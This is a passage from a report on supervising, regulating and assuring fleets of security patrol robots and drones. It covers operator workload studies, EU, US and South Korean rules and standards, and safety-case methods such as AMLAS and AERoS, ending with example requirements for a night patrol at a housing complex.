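The commander had help running the swarm. Other people changed the drones' batteries and walked among the vehicles at the launch area to reset them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its human work into five roles: a commander who planned, an operator, an engineer responsible for the swarm's health, a logistics and safety officer, and field support staff. A fleet operator who treats "one person, 100 robots" as a staffing plan would leave most of these jobs undone.

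Hunt and colleagues studied the effect of the number of robots by showing 34 people recruited online a series of seven-second clips, each with 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

Viewers tended to report more effort when the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next than people who had seen the same number twice in a row. When the number rose slightly, they tended to report the same effort or less. After changes of eight drones or more, these differences in effort faded and differences in accuracy appeared. Viewers were less accurate after a large increase and slightly more accurate after a large decrease.

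The effects were modest, and software can usually report a missing robot without human help. But the result on large increases suggests that supervisors may be least accurate when a lost link comes back and a dozen robots reappear on the console to be checked at once. As a precaution, the console could bring the robots back in small groups, with urgent alarms first.

### MDARS and calling a guard only for exceptions

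The MDARS developers wanted a system that would run itself until something unusual happened. *Controlling Multiple Security Robots in a Warehouse Environment*, by Everett, Gilbreath and colleagues, describes the 1994 design. Software on each robot filtered out nuisance alarms and passed on only intrusions it had confirmed. A central computer ranked these with other events, such as a lost robot, a failed self-test or a low battery. It gave the most urgent to the next free operator station, where a guard could steer the robot and aim its camera.

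The first version had one such station for up to eight robots, and the developers tested it with two real robots and four simulated ones. With only one station, a second alarm had to wait while the guard dealt with the first. Ranking the alarms reduces the harm from waiting, because a low battery can wait longer than an intruder, but it doesn't help when two intrusions happen at once.

Supervision by exception depends on the software recognising every exception, and in the Anniston trial it sometimes did not. The two robots were supposed to take turns, one patrolling while the other charged. If the first robot ran low early, the system correctly sent it to its charger but did not release the second until its scheduled time. Both robots then sat on their chargers, leaving the area unguarded. Each robot followed its instructions, so the fault lay in the schedule for the pair.

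Guards also caused a problem that the software failed to report. Someone twice pressed the Halt button while a robot was charging, which stopped the program that checked the battery. The battery charged fully, but the system still listed it as low and kept the robot at the charger. Laird and colleagues never found out why the button was pressed. They proposed disabling the button during charging, which would fix this fault, but a timer that warned of any unvisited area would have caught both this problem and the faulty schedule.

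The guards had about two hours of training, and their supervisors had three. Laird and colleagues thought the supervisors needed perhaps two weeks, and that the guards also needed considerably more than they got. Some guards refused to run the system at all. During training, the guards pointed out that the console showed a plan of the warehouse without its surroundings, and that they didn't know exactly where the building was. The engineers then added the neighbouring buildings and a north arrow. A few minutes with the guards during the design would have revealed the problem. Guards who don't know where an alarm came from take longer to respond, and a better detector can't make up for that delay.

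The control software never crashed during the trial, and after the handover to the guards a robot got lost only three times. Warehouse clutter caused two of these cases. The third followed a long power cut, during which a robot's battery ran flat before the control system recovered.

The original contract allowed one navigation failure per robot per shift. With eight robots and three shifts a day, guards could be interrupted 24 times a day, which is a lot for a system meant to run without disturbing them. The requirement for production models was no more than one lost robot a month.

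### Asylon's remote operations centre

Asylon's centre is outside Philadelphia, far from most of its customers' sites. The company's robot dogs carry out 300 to 350 missions a day, according to ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out*. If each mission lasted half an hour, an average of about seven dogs would be on a mission at any moment, and more at night if customers prefer night patrols. The company does not say how many operators work each shift at the centre, so the number of robots per person is unknown.

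On 24 December 2023, one of the robot dogs came round a container at a utility yard in California and found a woman with bolt cutters who had cut through the fence. She threw rocks at the robot, tried to push it over and then tried to take some copper cable. The operator watching the video helped mainly by recognising what was happening and alerting guards on the site, and the woman left without the cable as they began to respond.

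At Citizens Bank, the robot dog has found several fires in flower-bed mulch, which can ignite from a cigarette end or when damp. At Bayer's sites in Hawaii, Asylon's operators have reported forest fires and wild boar, according to Boston Dynamics. A detector trained only to tell intruders from staff would miss some of the most useful alarms, but a person watching video can notice things that nobody thought to list in advance.

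The bank credits the robots with helping to prevent crime and reports no major incident in almost seven years. But it opened the campus in 2018 and only began looking for alternatives to its earlier robot suppliers in 2022, so guards and other companies' robots account for part of that record. The campus might also have avoided major incidents without robots.

Asylon is moving closer to the MDARS approach. In March 2026, it announced software that screens all live video and passes anomalies to a person, with a launch planned for 2026, according to Security Today's *Asylon and NVIDIA Partner to Advance Robotic Physical AI* (2026). This should let each operator cover more robots and spend less time watching uneventful video, which people tire of. However, operators will then see only what the software selects. Asylon could measure how many events the software misses by having a second person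 watch a random sample of the unselected video.

### Requirements for alarms, workload and handover

An operator should measure alarm quality at the site where the robots will work, separately for day and night. The useful figures are the number of false alarms per robot per shift, the share of alarms that are real, and the share of staged intrusions that the system catches. Staged intrusions matter because nobody reports real intrusions that go unseen. If the system catches all of 59 varied and realistic attempts, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of such attempts. The operator should repeat the tests after any update to a learned detector or any change to its sensitivity.

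Workload limits should specify how long an alarm may wait, because a fixed number of robots per person is a poor guide to the delay. For the ring, a site might require that a person looks at 95 per cent of intrusion alarms within 30 seconds and at all of them within two minutes. Testers should check this in the busiest hour and again with every robot calling at once. If one supervisor cannot keep up, the system must automatically pass part of the queue to a second person, and the robots should wait in a safe state. This applies even where the law would allow one operator to run more robots.

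Each alarm needs one named person who is responsible for it until someone else accepts it. If nobody accepts it within a set time, the system should pass it to the next person on the list. The message should include the place, the time, the image, and whether a person has confirmed what the software detected. A cancellation must go to everyone who received the alarm, including any police officers already on their way, and each recipient should acknowledge it.

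Before the first patrol and at regular intervals afterwards, staff should test the emergency button by pressing it on the robot and checking that they hear a dispatcher. If the test fails, they should cover the button and put up a sign with the number to call.

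## What laws and standards require

Most of these tests are good practice rather than legal duties. Legal duties usually fall on the robot's maker or importer in Europe and on the employer in American workplaces. Standards are technical documents agreed by committees of engineers and companies, and they are voluntary unless a law, customer or insurer requires them. In the European Union, a product that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has listed for a particular law, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of that law.

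### Europe's rules for machines that drive themselves

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a company that builds a machine for its own use counts as a manufacturer. It excludes weapons, aircraft, vessels, and machines specially designed for military or police purposes. It probably still covers an ordinary robot dog bought by a police force, because the robot was not specially designed for police use.

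An autonomous mobile machine must either work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect nearby people, animals and obstacles. It may need both, depending on the risk assessment. The operator of a fenced depot could use an enclosed zone, but robots in a shopping centre need detection devices. A failed radio link must not create a hazard, and the control system must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders.

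The rules for remote supervisors may be stricter than some operators expect. The supervisory function may only start the robot, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or through cameras. The robot must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. Read literally, this means that robots that lose contact would have to stop rather than continue to patrol a fixed section of the site, so a European site would need guards or fixed cameras to cover an outage. The provision applies "where relevant", which leaves some room for argument.

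Steering a robot towards an intruder goes beyond those three actions, so the person at the console probably counts as a driver using remote control. In that case, the robot must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time. The regulation does not limit how many robots one person may supervise.

### Safety functions that learn

A safety function is a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. Braking for a pedestrian is a safety function, but choosing the next gate to visit usually isn't. The Machinery Regulation singles out safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An outside body must assess these, according to a European Parliament summary.

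The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. On a narrow reading, the term covers only software that keeps changing after sale. The regulation's references to a "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour support this reading. On a broad reading, the term covers any function developed through training, even if the maker has since frozen it. Intertek warns that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

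Under the narrow reading, a pedestrian detector that stops learning before it is sold could avoid the compulsory outside assessment for self-evolving functions, although it can miss a child just as easily as one that is still learning. Makers would be wise to plan for the broad reading until the Commission or a court settles the question.

The regulation also sets these design requirements:

- The maker fixes the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
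- A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at any time.
- Such a machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions, which are kept for one year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.

The regulation reserves these records for national authorities checking compliance. It gives an injured person no right to see them, so the records might not help a family in a dispute like the one over the K5 in Palo Alto.

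### When a fleet counts as one machine

The closest the regulation has to a fleet rule is its definition of machinery, which counts several machines as one if they are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" for the same purpose. The manufacturer's risk assessment must then include risks from their interactions, and the safety-related parts of the control system must work coherently across the whole assembly.

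Machines that share a purpose and depend on common control may legally count as a single whole. Production lines are the usual example, but a patrol fleet could also qualify. Three robots that work to stay evenly spaced around a ring of guard posts meet both conditions. Robots that share only a console are a weaker case, since each would do the same work without the others. If a fleet qualifies, the company that combined the robots may become the manufacturer of the whole fleet, even if it built none of them.

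This could fill an important gap by requiring someone to assess what happens when twelve individually approved robots meet in one aisle. However, the definition does not cover how to treat robots that join and leave during a shift. The regulation also sets no fleet-level limits, such as how many robots may fail together or request help at once.

### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because the act lists its use as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed how the act treats both kinds.

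Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in machinery. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, including rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. The legal commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as moved, not dropped. That is a fair description of the plan, but for about 18 months from January 2027, makers may face only the Machinery Regulation's existing provisions on learning.

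The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. The European Union explains in the preamble that an AI system qualifies only if its intended purpose, as defined by its provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for automation, convenience or better performance does not qualify. A learned pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes would qualify, but a learned route-chooser probably would not. An intruder detector is harder to classify because it is meant to protect people and property but does not make the robot itself safer. Makers have an incentive to describe borderline software as a navigation aid.

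The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. These uses include identifying people remotely by face and, for border authorities, detecting people. Moving machinery to its own regime does not appear to exempt a patrol robot's face recognition, because the use makes that system high-risk.

An exemption for older systems could matter more to fleets than to single robots. If one unit of a model is lawfully in use before the deadline, the maker can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An operator could then expand from one robot to a hundred under the old rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

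### Face recognition in public places

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in publicly accessible places, except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a threat of terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

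The prohibition also covers companies acting for the police, but not a shopping centre that uses robots for its own security. EU data-protection law still forbids the centre from identifying people by their faces unless they explicitly consent or another narrow exception applies. Detecting that a shape is a person does not identify anyone, so ordinary intruder detection falls outside the ban. None of these rules depends on the number of robots, although a fleet can follow someone across a district in a way a single robot cannot.

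### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers connected products, including most commercial patrol robots. It excludes certified aviation equipment and products made exclusively for defence or national security. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also ensure that their products have no known exploitable flaws when sold, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

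The act has no special rules for learned controllers or fleets, but it is directly relevant to common-cause failures such as the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots. The 24-hour reporting deadline depends on evidence of an actual attack, so a researcher's demonstration alone does not trigger it. An operator may therefore learn about a serious flaw from the news before any authority receives a report.

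### Workers, visitors and police robots in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to robots, so it relies mainly on this general duty. The duty protects workers, such as a cleaner whom a patrol robot might hit, but not visitors to the building.

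Federal product-safety law requires companies to report a substantial product hazard within 24 hours of learning about it, but it covers only consumer products, and a robot that a company leases to shopping centres probably isn't one. An injured visitor's main remedy is a lawsuit, which can compensate for an injury but doesn't require anyone to test the robot beforehand.

State and city rules mostly concern how police use robots. Since 2022, California has required police forces to get their governing body to approve a written policy before they use certain equipment, including uncrewed ground vehicles and drones. The policy must state how many of each they have. Under this law, San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police robots use deadly force in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. New York City requires its police to publish a policy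 for each surveillance technology. Since January 2021, Portland, Oregon, has banned private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

These rules give the public some say over police robots and surveillance, but they don't set a stopping distance or require a test of how the robots behave together. The California and New York rules also don't apply to a landlord who hires robot dogs for an apartment complex.

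### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Under Part 107, the current US rules for small commercial drones, a pilot may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both limits case by case, and operators need such permission to fly routine patrols from a remote centre.

On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would set requirements for remote identification, detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and certifying operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). The rule was not yet final in early December 2026. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, and the draft had been under White House review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

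The proposal would let one person oversee several highly automated drones. Companies using its simpler permits could have at most 25 active drones for aerial surveying or 100 for parcel delivery. These caps are among the few numerical limits on robot fleet size in any of these rules. They restrict how many drones can fail together, but 25 could still overload one supervisor.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would give drones right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. These exceptions matter for police patrols over cities because a helicopter pilot cannot easily see a small drone. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reported that more than half of the first-round comments were about right of way. A later government audit found gaps in the FAA's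 planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

A senior Department of Transportation official said in July that the final rule would closely resemble what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Operators cannot rely on that until the FAA publishes the rule.

### Armed patrols

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last substantially revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases against sudden attack.

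An armed patrol robot whose operator selects each target counts as semi-autonomous. If it loses its link to the operator, it must not select new targets by itself. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for retesting after changes to the system, including those from machine learning.

The directive binds only the US military, so it does not apply to Israel's Jaguar or to an American police force. It covers weapon systems, including those made up of several linked vehicles, but has no separate test for how a group of armed robots behaves when some of them fail.

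### South Korea

Since 17 November 2023, South Korea has allowed outdoor robots that pass a safety certification to use pavements, and its traffic law has treated them as pedestrians. The certification covers 16 items, including speed control, staying within the permitted area and crossing the road. Operators must also carry insurance. Patrol robots already work in Goyang and Jeonju.

The tests apply to the whole robot, so they check a learned component only through the robot's behavior. A maker therefore cannot avoid them by calling its software a navigation aid. A fixed set of tests can include only so many obstacles, but a folding table like the one in Goyang would be easy to add. The certification assesses robots individually, so it does not test whether ten of them will block a crossing together.

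Since September 2023, South Korea has required anyone filming in public with a moving camera to show that they are filming, for example with a light or a sign. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that analyses biometric data in criminal investigations.

### Standards for individual robots

The international standard ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, which fetch things, carry people or support their movements. It is also a natural reference for other robots that work among the public. It excludes robots that fly or float, those faster than 20 kilometres per hour, and military or "public force" robots, so it does not cover a police patrol robot or an MDARS vehicle at its top speed. ISO later drafted a replacement standard covering service robots in general.

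The ISO 10218 series covers industrial robots, which are mostly arms. The new 2025 editions have one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The second part can apply to several robots in one work cell, but engineers know a cell's layout in advance and can fence it off. The series does not cover a wheeled patrol robot without an arm.

UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, information, education and entertainment robots, including commercial robots that operate near the public. It addresses hazards such as fire, electric shock, tipping over and striking people. Compliance is useful evidence about the safety of a single robot like the K5, but it does not show that a fleet covers a site.

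None of these standards deals fully with robots that fall when their motors lose power. ISO 25785-1, still a draft, would set requirements for industrial mobile robots that must balance, whether on legs or wheels. Even when finished, it would not be written for robot dogs that patrol among residents, because its scope is industrial.

### Standards for learned safety functions

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industry standards build on it. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The robots in the beta-factor example have one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, which is 100 times that limit.

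The limit applies to each safety function, so the number of failures still grows with the fleet. If each robot's braking function fails dangerously once per million hours, ten robots running day and night have such a failure about once every 11 years. A hundred robots with the same failure rate have one about every 14 months.

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before modern machine learning became common. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. It also covers common-cause failures and includes a checklist for estimating β, the fraction of failures that have a common cause, but it mainly addresses redundant channels within one safety system rather than separate robots on patrol.

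ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, in 2024 to help apply functional safety to AI. It gives guidance, not requirements. It distinguishes how AI affects safety and how well existing methods can check it:

| AI technology | Meaning in TR 5469 | Possible patrol example |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Existing safety standards are enough to check it | MNS, the route-chooser with three artificial neurons |
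| Class II | Existing standards are not enough, but extra methods can close the gap | A pedestrian detector with a narrow task and extensive tests |
| Class III | No known set of methods is enough | A large model that controls the robot directly |

The examples are illustrative, and an assessor might classify them differently. A learned planner that works behind an independent safety filter needs less evidence than one that decides when to brake. ISO and IEC have been developing a fuller specification, TS 22440, to follow the report.

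British regulators have asked for similar separation. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants said that tests must show that the AI and the safety system are independent of each other. They also concluded that approval is complicated because there are no established standards for autonomous robots.

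### Whether any standard covers a fleet

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues proposed a method for assuring robot swarms in *AERoS* (2023). They wrote that ISO 13482 and ISO 10218 cover individual robots but not safety problems that emerge from a swarm, and they found the same gap in several guides to machine learning and autonomy. This still appears to be true of the robot standards described above. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 updated the rules for installations but did not extend them to robots that coordinate across an open site.

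Some industrial documents address groups of mobile robots. The American R15.08 series includes requirements for installing them on a site, and the German VDA 5050 interface lets one control system direct vehicles from different makers. But VDA 5050 specifies messages, so complying with it is not evidence of safety. A fleet-level rule would set limits such as the requirement in *AERoS* that fewer than five robots request human intervention at once.

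| Rule | Whom it binds | Status | Learned components | Fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers, importers, distributors | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions; limits and logs | Only machines that work as "an integral whole" |
| AI Act: safety components in machinery | Machine makers | New requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Requirements will move into the Machinery Regulation | No separate rule |
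| AI Act: listed high-risk uses | Providers and users | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Risk management, data, oversight, accuracy | No separate rule |
| AI Act: live face recognition | Police and those acting for them | In force since 2 February 2025 | Banned in public, with exceptions | No separate rule |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers, distributors | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | No separate rule | Indirectly, through shared flaws |
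| US workplace law | Employers | In force | No specific robot standard | No separate rule |
| California police equipment law | Police forces | In force since 2022 | No separate rule | Policy must state quantities |
| FAA Part 107 | Drone pilots | In force | No separate rule | One drone per pilot, unless waived |
| FAA Part 108 | Drone operators and makers | Proposed; not final in early December 2026 | Performance requirements for the drone | Caps on fleet size under permits |
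| Directive 3000.09 | US military | Revised January 2023 | New tests after learning changes the system | No separate test |
| South Korean robot certification | Makers and operators of outdoor robots | In force since 17 November 2023 | Tests the whole robot | Individual robots only |
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary | 2014 edition; wider replacement drafted | No specific method | Individual robots |
| ISO 10218 | Voluntary | 2025 editions | No specific method | Robots within an installation |
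| UL 3300 | Voluntary | Published | No specific method | Individual robots |
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary | 2010 edition | Advises against AI fault correction at level 2 and above | Shared failures within a safety system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Voluntary guidance | Published 2024; TS 22440 to follow | Classifies AI by use and by how well engineers can check it | No separate rule |
| ISO 25785-1 | Voluntary | Draft | Not established | Not established |

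### Deployments between the rules

Among ground machines, purpose-built police robots are the least covered by laws and standards. The Machinery Regulation and ISO 13482 exclude them, and the Pentagon's directive does not apply to police. A police force can still use its purchase contract to require the maker to follow these documents, which is probably the quickest way to close the gap.

Regulation is also weak for privately run robots in American malls and apartment complexes. Workplace law protects the staff, but police rules do not apply, and product-safety law probably doesn't either. Visitors and residents depend largely on the operator's caution and the threat of lawsuits.

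Uncrewed patrol boats fall outside the Machinery Regulation, but the international collision regulations of 1972 apply to them as they do to crewed vessels. Those rules require a proper lookout and determine which vessel gives way when two meet. They do not cover how a flotilla should respond when one satellite failure disables every boat in it.

A mixed fleet can also fall under more than one set of laws. At a European depot with robot dogs and drones, machinery law would apply to the dogs and aviation law would apply to the drones. Each maker could comply with its own rules without anyone checking whether a drone's emergency landing site lies on a dog's patrol route. The site operator should assign that check to a named person, whether or not the law treats the fleet as one machine.

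## Building and testing a safety case for a learned patrol fleet

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated operating conditions. In a mixed fleet, the site operator would use it to record that someone has checked the drones' landing sites against the robot dogs' routes. Regulators and customers can examine the operator's reasoning as well as the test results.

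Suppose an operator wants six wheeled robots to patrol a housing complex from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. A learned controller chooses each robot's next destination, ordinary navigation software drives it there, and a safety filter checks every command. One remote supervisor watches all six.

### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has six main elements according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026).

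| Element | Meaning | Example for the housing complex |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The fleet is acceptably safe to patrol at night |
| Context | How to interpret the claim | Six robots on paved paths, wet or dry, from 22:00 to 06:00 |
| Strategy | How to divide a goal into smaller ones | Treat collisions, unwatched areas and lost contact separately |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true | The map shows every staircase |
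| Justification | Why a choice is acceptable | A touch at 0.25 metres per second should not injure a child |
| Solution | Evidence that directly supports a goal | Results of braking tests with a child-sized dummy |

Engineers keep dividing goals until they reach claims that evidence can support directly. The diagram makes missing evidence easy to spot, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that the notation offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. For example, a diagram can look complete even if the only evidence for a braking claim is ten tests in an empty car park.

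Sound safety arguments for each of six robots also don't show that the fleet is safe, since six robots that stop safely in the same place could block a fire exit. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, makes the same point about drone swarms.

### AMLAS: six stages for a learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. The table shows how the method applies to the software that detects people for the housing fleet.

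| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides what the component must do to keep the whole system safe | Detect people early enough for the robot to stop |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into something measurable | Detect 99.9 per cent of people within 6 metres |
| 3. Data | Gathers data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Night images of adults, children, wheelchair users and people lying down |
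| 4. Learning | Trains the model, tests it and records the design choices | Log why the team chose this network |
| 5. Verification | Checks the model independently, on data not used in training | Images from a complex that the developers never saw |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole robot and monitors it in use | Stop the patrol if a broken lamp leaves a path too dark |

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If verification fails, the team returns to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images or to reconsider the requirement.

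Stage 2 is difficult because engineers must turn a safety requirement about people into a measurable limit on the model's output. In an example from the guidance, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. For the model, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Engineers can measure that, but they need a separate limit for pedestrians the model misses altogether.

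Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem. Engineers may prove that a network still recognises one image when every pixel changes slightly, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that such a proof is little evidence of how the network performs in rain.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. Its scoping stage takes into account other parts of the robot that help keep it safe, such as a safety filter. York has published companion guidance, SACE, for the safety case of a complete autonomous system, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*.

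### Extending AMLAS to trial-and-error learning

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. This describes a person detector but not a patrol controller trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from experience it generates itself. Hawkins and colleagues expected their advice on requirements and data to be useful for reinforcement learning too, but did not adapt the whole method.

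*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) makes that adaptation and calls it AMLAS-RL. The main change is in stage 3, which now produces three plans instead of datasets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for independent verification. The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the controller. The four data qualities now apply to the simulator. For example, it must reproduce real movement accurately and cover all the places where the robot will work.

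They tried the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in unsafe zones. The verification team used random trials, targeted trials that began close to the obstacle, and a mathematical model built from 5,000 more trials.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000) | Random trials (500) | Trials starting near the obstacle (250) | Mathematical model |
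|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in an unsafe zone | No more than 20 in any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to pass the general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advised returning to stage 3. A patrol controller could fail in the same way, performing well on typical nights but poorly whenever a robot starts in a dead end.

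The example also shows how easily a team can overinterpret a passing result. A score of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate between about 57 and 63 per cent, so the developers' tests did not establish that the true rate meets the required 60. The requirement for unsafe zones limits every mission, but the results give only averages. An average of 15.5 steps can include many missions that exceed 20.

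The published formulas for the mathematical model also swap the codes for arriving and colliding. As written, they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results make sense, so this is probably a slip in the paper, but it shows why someone other than the author should check each translation from words into mathematics.

AMLAS-RL has so far covered one simulated vehicle, with a trial on a real robot planned. No published extension seems to cover several controllers that learn together, which is how most learned patrol controllers train. Burton, who worked on AMLAS-RL, and two colleagues argue that assurance for AI-based autonomy still has gaps compared with assurance for conventional safety-critical systems. They expect that closing these gaps will take several extensions to existing methods, used together (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025, *Effective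 and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*).

### AERoS: requirements for a swarm

Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted AMLAS to robot swarms in AERoS. They kept its six stages but applied them to emergent behaviour instead of machine learning. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from the robots' interactions and isn't programmed into any one robot. A learned patrol fleet needs assurance for both the learned controller and the behaviour that emerges when six robots running it interact. AERoS leaves learning within individual robots to AMLAS, and there seems to be no published example that combines the two.

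Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom. The requirements cover normal operation, operation with some faults, and the worst acceptable case. These are some of them:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Hard collisions (faster than 0.5 m/s), no faults | Fewer than 1 a day for the whole swarm |
| Hard collisions, with faults | Fewer than 2 a day |
| Speed within 3 m of an attendee | Below 0.25 m/s |
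| Speed within 2 m of a trained worker | Below 0.5 m/s |
| Approaches within 2 m of a person | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 seconds, or 20 with faults |
| 10 per cent of robots lose all communication | Less than 0.1 per cent more hard collisions; less than 10 per cent more stationary robots and encounters with people |
| Supervision | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots |

Most of these limits are easy to test because they state a number and a condition. A requirement such as "The swarm shall be safe around visitors" would give a tester nothing to measure. The limits also apply to the swarm as a whole, so adding robots makes them harder to meet, as it should.

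The exception is the 0.1 per cent limit. If the swarm normally has one hard collision every two days, a 0.1 per cent increase means one extra collision in about five and a half years, which no practical trial could detect. A fixed ceiling, such as the limit of two collisions a day when there are faults, is far easier to check.

Other limits would not transfer to a patrol. The cloakroom robots must weigh less than 3 kilograms, and a Knightscope K5 moving at the same speed has about 45 times as much kinetic energy. The swarm may also operate only where people carry devices that report their location to the robots, and a burglar would not carry one. If robots needed help as often as those in the earlier fan-out example, twenty of them would give one supervisor nearly twice as much work as a person can do.

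Abeywickrama and colleagues present the thresholds as examples. One safety engineer reviewed them, and the researchers used a simulation of a laboratory arena four metres square to check all but the one about personal devices. An operator can copy the form of these requirements but needs to work out new numbers for each site.

### An illustrative set for a housing complex at night

The requirements below illustrate what an operator might write for the six robots in the housing complex. They are not a standard, and the operator would need to justify each number in the safety case.

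| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Robots travel at no more than 1.3 m/s, slowing to 0.7 m/s where they have less than 6 m of clear view, and to 0.25 m/s where they have less than 3 m or a person is within 2 m | Night runs on wet paving, with child-sized dummies emerging from behind parked cars; outside cameras measure speed |
| 2. No robot touches a person while moving faster than 0.25 m/s, even when another robot is faulty | A search for the worst simulated encounters, staged trials, and an investigation of every contact in service |
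| 3. No working robot stops within 2 m of a fire exit or staircase for more than 10 seconds, and staff remove a broken one within 10 minutes | A formal check of the stopping rule, simulation, and tracked robots with faults triggered beside each exit |
| 4. No point goes unvisited for more than 300 seconds, or 400 seconds in the ten minutes after one robot fails | A search for the worst simulated patrol, tests against an observant intruder, and full nights on site with a robot switched off at the worst moment |
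| 5. A robot that loses contact slows after 5 seconds and parks clear of exits within 2 minutes, while the rest meet the 400-second limit | Staff disconnect each robot's radio in turn during a patrol |
| 6. If all the robots lose contact, guards take over within 10 minutes | Unannounced drills in which staff cut the shared link |
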